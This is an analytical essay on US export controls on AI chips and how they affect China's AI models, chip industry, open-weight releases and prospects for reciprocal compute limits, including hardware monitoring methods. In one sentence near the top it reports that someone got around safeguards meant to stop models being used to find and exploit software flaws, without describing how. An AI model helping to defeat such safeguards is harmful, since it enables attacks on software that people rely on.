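The US government has also restricted models directly. In a letter on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Someone had reportedly found a way around the safeguards against using the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).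 A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, and international access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

This order was not aimed only at China, and Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies. The clearest effects were on allies, whose businesses lost access without warning. The French president said that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

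Such incidents make Chinese open-weight models more attractive as insurance, because no government can switch them off. Moonshot announced one, Kimi K3, two weeks after access returned. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American government test in which K3 broke through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and renting

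Export controls usually give buyers some warning. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the 2022 rules. Other Chinese companies placed large orders before the 2023 revision and later stockpiled foreign memory. A stockpile delays the effect of a control but doesn't prevent it, so it is misleading to judge the controls by how well Chinese models did in the first year or two.

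Smuggling adds to China's supply of chips, but nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but said the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025, but this figure is also very uncertain. Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a third country, declare that the servers will stay there, and then send them on to China. A licence system that relies on the buyer's declaration will not detect this unless someone later checks that the servers are still there.

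The Megaspeed investigation shows how slowly such checks can work. Megaspeed provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. This was legal, but investigators suspect that it also illegally diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and the Singapore police inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

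EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's statement did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing, so the Megaspeed case is better evidence of weak supervision than of Nvidia's complicity. House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department whether anyone halted its inquiry.

Renting may have become the most important of these routes. By one estimate, Chinese companies are renting slightly more computing power abroad in 2026 than Huawei's new chips will provide. Renting had started to become harder even before the new rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia had told its overseas partners that at least 51% of their business must be non-Chinese, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. This increase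 suggests that smugglers can't meet the demand.

### Have the controls slowed China's models?

Chinese developers have said for years that they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in a December 2025 technical paper on its V3.2 model that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computation to train it.

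Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse weak results or win government support. The V3.2 paper is more convincing because DeepSeek explained a specific weakness to other researchers and planned to correct it with more compute. Tencent also had little to gain by telling its shareholders in November 2026 that restrictions could delay its next model.

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip that the first controls allowed and that lost little except connection speed. DeepSeek's engineers found clever ways to work around the slower connections. The models' success is often cited as evidence that restrictions don't work. It shows that the 2022 rules were easy to overcome, but it is much weaker evidence about the later rules, which cut the computing power of legally available chips by 85%.

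Chinese models have not clearly fallen further behind American ones. If controls had been very effective, the gap should have widened as old chips wore out and American companies built far larger data centres. The gap may be about to widen, or Chinese developers may have made up for the missing compute with better methods and distillation. In either case, if the best Chinese models are only six to nine months behind, controls have probably delayed them by months, not years, so far, unless China would otherwise have taken the lead.

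A shortage of chips also affects how many people can use AI, since each answer takes computing power. But use of AI in China has grown quickly, and no good study has estimated how much faster it would have grown with more chips. There is no sign that the controls have made China accept any rule on its own AI.

### Have they made China more self-reliant?

China buys far more of its own AI chips than it did in 2022. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and in October that it had fallen to practically zero. Nvidia had an interest in exaggerating its losses, and the figures leave out chips that Chinese companies smuggled, rented or already owned. But Chinese chipmakers' accounts show the same change. Cambricon, a designer of AI chips in Beijing, reported revenue of 2.88 billion yuan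 for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier.

Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 study of technological decoupling by Han, Jiang and Mei as evidence that earlier American restrictions also appear to have encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology with their own.

China's government was already pursuing self-reliance in technology before the controls. It set up a large fund for chipmakers in 2014 and made self-reliance a national priority in its plan for 2016 to 2020. The controls changed the behaviour of private companies. While Tencent and ByteDance could buy Nvidia's chips, they had little reason to buy worse Chinese ones, and helping Huawei fix its software would have been a distraction. Once Nvidia became an unreliable supplier, helping Huawei became worthwhile.

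Restrictions on Nvidia's chips give Huawei more customers, but restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many chips it can make. Huawei would benefit more from a ban on Nvidia's chips alone. Critics who say the controls built China's chip industry are usually describing the effect on demand, while supporters who say the controls hold it back are usually describing the effect on supply.

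### Did restrictions push China towards open models?

Open-weight models appeal to a country that fears losing access to foreign technology. Huawei had already taken a similar approach with phones. After American restrictions cut it off from parts of Google's Android system, it developed an open operating system that other companies could also build on.

Jin and colleagues tested whether developers turned to open models when the United States tightened its policy. On GitHub, a website where programmers publish software, a programmer who wants to change someone else's project usually "forks" it, which makes a personal copy. The researchers counted each project's forks in the weeks around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared language-model projects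 with other software, and activity they linked to China with activity they linked to the United States.

| Activity linked to | Increase in weekly forks per language-model project |
|---|---|
| China | 0.143 |
| United States | 0.012 |
| Difference | 0.131 |

An increase of 0.143 copies a week means one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, which is small for a single project but could add up over many. The Chinese-linked increase was about 12 times the American one, and the difference was largest around the controls that directly restricted chips. One would expect this pattern if restrictions made open models more valuable in China.

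The study still can't show that the restrictions caused the increase. The researchers did not know where the programmers were, so they assigned each fork to China if it happened before 18:00 and to the United States if it happened later. GitHub records time in UTC. If the study also used UTC, the "Chinese" series includes the whole European working day and the morning on the American east coast. The Chinese series also covers 18 hours of each day, while the American one covers six, so if activity worldwide had risen evenly through the day, the Chinese-linked increase would have been three times the American one. The actual ratio is much higher, so the choice of hours can't explain all of the difference, but it makes the size of China's response very uncertain.

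DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and a popular new Chinese model would lead to more copying even without the controls. Comparing language-model projects with other software accounts for changes that affect all programmers, but not changes that affect AI alone. With only four events, one coincidence like this can matter a lot.

The study's evidence that Chinese research shifted towards saving compute after 2022 has a similar weakness. Jin and colleagues compared the number of author contributions on the subject, not the share of each country's research devoted to it. China's output of AI papers was growing quickly overall, which would widen the gap between the countries even if Chinese researchers had not changed their priorities.

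China was already promoting open-source software before the 2022 controls, including in its plan for 2021 to 2025. For a little-known company, publishing a model is also a cheap way to attract users abroad. Restrictions probably strengthened these motives. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and Z.ai and Moonshot, which had kept some of their models closed, moved towards openness. Jin and colleagues describe this as a search for resilience, which fits what companies did, but ordinary competition for users could also explain it.

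If restrictions did contribute, they helped spread Chinese AI abroad, which American officials did not want. Researchers at American companies use Chinese models openly in their papers, but American patents rarely mention them, although they often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Jin and colleagues suspect that company lawyers prefer not to disclose Chinese models, so patents probably understate how much American companies use them.

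### Slower at first, more independent later

The claims that controls slowed China's AI and that they built its chip industry sound like opposites, but they mostly describe different years:

| Period | Access to American compute | Main effect in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | Slightly weaker chips, stockpiles and legal renting | Higher costs, and modest delays at most |
| 2025 and 2026 | Frequent reversals, smuggling and large-scale renting | Reported shortages, and a rapid shift to Chinese chips |
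| Late 2020s | Depends on enforcement and on Beijing | Possibly less need for American chips, if Chinese factories can expand |

A company that switches to Huawei chips in 2026 loses time rewriting software and gets less computing power for its money, but by 2029 the switch may have given it a dependable supplier. The delay in 2026 could matter more than independence in 2030 if AI systems soon do much of the research on their successors. If progress is steadier, independence will matter more.

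History suggests that controls on technology rarely last. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite Britain's failed attempt to keep its textile machinery from rivals during the Industrial Revolution, and they see little evidence that a gap in chip performance would last long either. But a control that eventually fails can still matter for years. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, so China built its own system, BeiDou. China no longer needs GPS, but replacing it took more than 20 years, with BeiDou reaching global coverage only in 2020.

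## Would more restrictions, or restraint abroad, change China's course?

Tighter American controls would probably delay China's best models by some additional months, and looser ones would bring them sooner. If only American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would probably catch up, though perhaps not as fast as one would expect from the present gap. Only an agreement between the two governments would commit China to a limit on its own models, and inspectors could not yet check compliance with all of it.

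The likeliest effects on each part of China's course are these:

| Future | Best models | Use of AI | Technology | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls | Slower, by months at first | Somewhat slower | More Chinese chips, and fewer chips overall | No new limits |
| Looser controls | Faster | Faster | More American chips, if Beijing lets them in | No new limits |
| American slowdown alone | Closer to the frontier, but perhaps improving more slowly | Little change | Little change | No new limits |
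| Reciprocal agreement | Slower, if the limit is strict | Little change, if the limit covers only training | Monitored chips | A first binding limit |

### How long a delay does a compute lead buy?

A short calculation converts a lead in compute into a lead in time. Suppose the leader has g times its rival's compute, and the compute used to train the best models grows r-fold a year. The rival reaches the leader's present level once its own compute has grown g-fold. If that takes t years, then

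r^t = g, so t = ln g / ln r

where ln is the natural logarithm. In early November 2026 the largest American AI data centre had about 14 times the compute of Huawei's site at Horinger. With g = 14 and r = 4, the lag is about 1.9 years.

A growth rate of four is now a little low. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The table gives the lag in months for several ratios:

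| Ratio (g) | What it compares | r = 4 | r = 5 | r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | National totals, low estimate | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| 11 | National totals, if the US tightens controls | 21 | 18 | 16 |
| 14 | Largest US site and Horinger, early November | 23 | 20 | 18 |
| 18 | The same sites, late November | 25 | 22 | 19 |

The observed lag is much shorter, averaging seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. At fivefold annual growth, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute lead of only 2.6 times. Chinese laboratories have therefore done about as well as if they had five times the compute implied by the 14-fold ratio.

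Nobody trains a model on a whole country's chips. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories do not use much of the world's AI compute, and they need chips to serve customers and test ideas as well as to train models. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory. CSIS judged that China could match the leading American training runs of the time, on about 100,000 chips, but that a single model might need millions by 2030.

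The formula also assumes that a model's ability depends only on its training compute. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, an American model from the following year, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 170 times as many. Under the formula, that ratio implies a lag of about three years, far longer than any gap Epoch AI has observed. Efficient design, methods published abroad and distillation all improve a model without adding much to its training compute. Rented foreign chips do add to it, but a comparison of domestic data centres doesn't count them.

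Estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones depend somewhat on the method. A Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier American one, so a researcher has to compare it with the American model that scored just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth curve fitted to the American scores. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers the curve in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, because the other two methods make the gap look too long or too short.

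Finally, the formula assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same rate. If the rival's grows only s-fold a year, the lag gets longer each year by

1 − ln s / ln r

years. With the frontier growing fivefold and China fourfold, this adds less than two months a year. If China managed only 2.5-fold growth, it would add five.

Training compute at the frontier may not keep growing fivefold a year either. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so training runs can grow faster than that for long only if they use a growing share of the world's chips. If frontier growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, a 14-fold lead would amount to 2.9 years, because a rival growing at that rate would take longer to reach the leader's current level.

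### If AI does the research

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a compute lead will matter more as AI takes over AI research. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments and so find better methods. Once models do much of the research, more chips also let it run more AI researchers. The leader's progress would then speed up more than its rival's, and the rival would fall further behind every year.

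If AI speeds up both sides' progress equally, though, the weaker side's lag in time shrinks. Suppose progress becomes twice as fast everywhere, as if compute grew 25-fold a year instead of fivefold. A 14-fold lead would then amount to ten months instead of 20, but the weaker side would be just as far behind in ability.

In early 2026, the best models may have started improving faster, so that the same gap in ability amounted to fewer months. The best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by 14 points a year, a rate at which an 8-point gap equals a lag of about seven months. But Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and only four months. The comparison is between open and closed models rather than Chinese and American ones, and a few large releases could explain the result. Still, it is a reason not to treat a shorter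 lag as proof that China is catching up in ability.

Whether a compute lead compounds also depends on who can use the best models for AI research. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already use American models to speed up their own work. They cannot use a model that an American company keeps for itself. A compute lead will therefore probably matter more if American companies use their strongest models in research long before releasing them.

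### Tighter controls

The case for tighter controls is that compute is what China lacks most. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek say so themselves. Anthropic wants the United States to stop chip smuggling, close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and act against distillation. It thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

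The formula gives a rough estimate of what such measures could achieve. At fivefold growth, each halving of China's compute adds about five months to the lag. Smuggled chips made up about a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025, so losing them would add three months. If China also lost the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents it rents abroad, the total would be about six months. The delay would grow gradually, because better enforcement stops new chips from arriving but does not remove those already in China.

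Adding six months to America's present lead of six to nine would bring it to 12 to 15 months, the low end of Anthropic's range. But this assumes Chinese developers could not make up for the lost chips in other ways. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with 11 times China's compute, and for that ratio the formula gives a lead of 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's range. A lead that long would therefore require America's compute advantage to translate almost fully into a lead in AI development, which has not happened so far.

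*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes the release of open-weight models, but its reasoning also applies to partial enforcement of restrictions. Someone denied a model may still obtain its abilities by developing their own, stealing the weights, distilling it or using a rival's. If each route succeeds at a constant yearly rate, the rates add. Suppose a laboratory would need two years on average to develop an ability alone and one year to get it by distillation. With both routes open, the average wait is 1 / (0.5 + 1) years, or eight months. If blocking accounts halved the rate for distillation, the average wait would rise only to a year.

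Commey assumes that the routes are independent, but here they are not. A laboratory needs chips to train on the answers it copies, so Anthropic expects chip controls to weaken distillation too. The two measures are therefore more effective together than they are in the example.

Many American politicians agree with Anthropic. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill on remote access, and a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2. According to Lawfare, that act would let Congress block exports of advanced chips to adversaries, much as it oversees arms sales. The White House AI adviser criticised the act. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's November essay backs the act and two other bills, MATCH and Chip Security.

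Opponents argue that tighter rules would do American companies more harm than good. Brookings made this case against the GAIN AI Act, which would require companies to certify that they had given American buyers first refusal before they could get a licence to sell advanced chips to China. It expected this requirement to undermine the world market for American chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the contest has many losers and no winners. Qi reports that Chinese experts warned in the *Global Times* that the American approach could split the AI supply chain.

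Tighter controls would affect more than the best models. Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that they would widen the gap with America in the use of AI "in the short term", as quoted in CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Chinese companies would also have to rely more on Huawei, which already cannot meet demand.

A very large American lead carries a different risk. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. It warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American development before the lead became permanent. Nobody can put a probability on this, but the risk would grow as the controls became more successful.

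### Looser controls

Looser controls would let China buy better American chips while keeping it some distance behind. Rhodium Group, a research firm, contrasts this "sliding scale" with the Biden administration's attempt to freeze the level of chips China could buy, which left those chips further behind the best American ones every year. Nvidia argues that if it couldn't sell to China, China would buy from Huawei instead and help Huawei improve.

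If China had let in all 750,000 H200 chips that the United States cleared for sale, its compute would have grown by more than a third from its level at the end of 2025. By the formula, that would have shortened the lag by about two and a half months. More chips would also make AI services cheaper and easier to expand.

Even if Washington permits sales, China may keep blocking them. Money is another limit, particularly for start-ups, as Chan told Congress in April 2026.

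In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese companies use American chips at home, which frees China's own chips for export. Huawei and Alibaba then build cheap data centres across the Global South and run Chinese models in them. In that case, selling American chips to China would help Huawei abroad, even though Huawei would lose customers at home.

It is less certain whether chip sales would slow China's drive for self-reliance. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge" but dismissed the idea that imports would slow self-sufficiency. Beijing could buy Nvidia's chips for a few years and keep subsidising Huawei. A looser policy would not make China accept new rules unless the United States asked for some in exchange.

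### A slowdown by American laboratories alone

In November, Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not "build AI first". He instead proposed a speed limit, under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Bauschard explains that the September essay allows democracies to slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects.

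One such wait would use up between a fifth and a half of a six-to-nine-month lead, but companies would have to wait again at each large advance. If such an advance came every year and China did not slow down, the waits would use up the lead in two to four and a half years. Amodei also hoped in September for an extra year or two to make AI safer, which is more than the present lead could provide. That helps explain why the plan combines a slowdown with export controls and, eventually, talks.

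In a MIRI paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began. The estimate treats the current gap as the time needed to catch up, which assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep up their speed even with no one advancing ahead of them.

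Restraint abroad might slow Chinese laboratories, because they learn from American models. Once one company has shown that an approach works, others can skip many failed experiments. Chinese laboratories also train their models on American models' answers, a practice called distillation, and use American models to write code. An unnamed former ByteDance researcher cited by Anthropic said that distillation spares Chinese laboratories from investing in their own data. American research papers help less than they used to, since the leading American companies now publish little about their methods.

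The effect of American restraint would depend largely on whether companies stopped training new models or only delayed releasing them. If they stopped training but kept selling their current models, Chinese developers could copy those until they had nearly caught up, and would then have to advance on their own. If the companies kept training but delayed releases, Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy, and the American lead would keep growing in private. Delaying releases would slow China more, but would do less about the danger of AI that improves itself inside a company.

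Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on having a leader to follow. If the pace halved when American companies stopped, a seven-month gap would take 14 months to close. Chinese progress would probably not stop, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and others develop their own methods. A long American pause would therefore still end with China in front, though later than MIRI's figure of six months suggests.

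Amodei's critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump against slowing down. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, but finds Anthropic's own safety standards far too low. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

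According to Stan, the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang called the September proposal hostile because Amodei accepts that pacing will need China's cooperation but also asks for restrictions to hold China back. The *Global Times* published the remark, so it may reflect the official line more than what Chinese laboratories would do. But an American slowdown with new controls would be unlikely to persuade Beijing to follow.

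### A reciprocal agreement

MIRI's strict draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Governments would find the world's AI chips, bring them into monitored data centres and track new ones from the factory. They would also ban some research into better methods, which would let developers build stronger models within the limit.

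This limit is very low. Training DeepSeek's V3 took three times as many operations, so nobody could legally train a similar model. People could still use existing models, and AI could continue to spread through China's economy. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead. That might appeal to China, although American companies would keep the stronger models they already had. The two countries would also need others to join, because Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years.

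Less ambitious deals are possible, such as a cap near today's frontier or a shared waiting period. If Goldstein and Salib are right that China will not accept second place, even these would have to let China catch up or apply to both countries at the same level of ability. American officials may refuse those terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants companies held accountable for their AI but also wants to stay ahead of China, according to Qi.

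### What inspectors could check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI chips by how close they are to working, and the methods a treaty needs most are the least ready.

| What to check | Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Electricity use and infrared images | Usable now | Cannot tell AI training from, say, climate modelling |
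| Rented compute | Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Leaves out private data centres |
| Whether chips are training a model | Software that classifies power and network patterns | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Who is renting | Identity checks | Near-term | Customers can split work between providers |
| How much a chip has calculated | A meter built into the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
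| Whether a training run kept to a limit | Cryptographic proof | Among the least mature | Not ready for use in a treaty |

The classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but many of their alarms could be false in practice. If one workload in 100 were a training run, and the software correctly classified 95% of training runs and 95% of other workloads, about five of every six alarms would be false. Inspectors would need access to the site to tell which alarms were real.

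A high limit on training compute is easier to verify than a low one. About 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed can complete 10²⁴ operations in a month. They would draw little more than a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary building. Completing 10²⁶ operations in a month would take 100,000 chips and well over 100 megawatts. Satellites would probably find the larger site but not the smaller one. Enforcing MIRI's low limit therefore depends on knowing where nearly every chip is, through factory records, intelligence agencies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

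Meters inside chips would help, and Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations. But engineers designed those counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started now, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2034. Ansari thinks that even meters that could be defeated would be good enough if tampering left traces, as it does with the seals and cameras that international inspectors use at nuclear sites.

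Research is harder to check than chips. Finding a way to train the same model with half the compute may require only a small computer and a notebook. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and on whistleblowers, who would face serious risks in China. A company can also spread training over several sites, or do dangerous work with a model it trained before the agreement. Inspectors could therefore soon verify a limit on very large training runs at known sites, but not yet a general promise to stop improving AI.

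### Do controls give leverage or destroy trust?

Controls can be a bargaining tool only if the United States is willing to lift them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told The Wire China (2025) that strong controls on chips "should not be up for negotiation". Amodei would also keep them in place during talks. Anthropic argues that talks would go better if America had a large lead. But if the controls would stay whatever China agreed to, they give it no reason to agree to anything.

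Goldstein and Salib's proposal avoids this problem because China could escape the pressure by accepting a mutual slowdown. For that to work, Beijing must believe that the United States would carry out its threat and that it would lift the pressure once China complied. The second is harder to believe after four years of controls that, according to Rhodium Group, the Biden administration designed to maximize the American lead.

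The Trump administration has been willing to trade away export controls, but for things other than limits on AI. Rhodium Group calls the administration's 2025 reversal on H20 exports both a bargaining chip and an implicit admission that China's own pressure worked. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that this kind of deal-making has replaced any coherent technology strategy. If Washington lifts controls in exchange for revenue or rare earths, it cannot offer the same concession for limits on AI.

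China has leverage of its own. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes a China that negotiates more confidently than in earlier trade talks, depends less on the American market, and has shown it will withhold minerals and magnets. A threat to hold back China's AI could therefore hurt both countries instead of producing a deal.

A limited exchange would require less trust. The United States could license a batch of chips for data centres that both countries monitored, and license more if the monitoring worked. Either side could stop after any step without giving up much. China would get computing power sooner than Huawei could supply it, and American officials would learn whether Beijing would accept inspection.

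Such a deal will get harder with time. Ansari warns that meters in chips are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and the secure designs may not be ready before that changes. As Chinese companies move to Ascend chips, access to Nvidia's will matter less to them, and any monitoring system will depend more on Huawei's cooperation.
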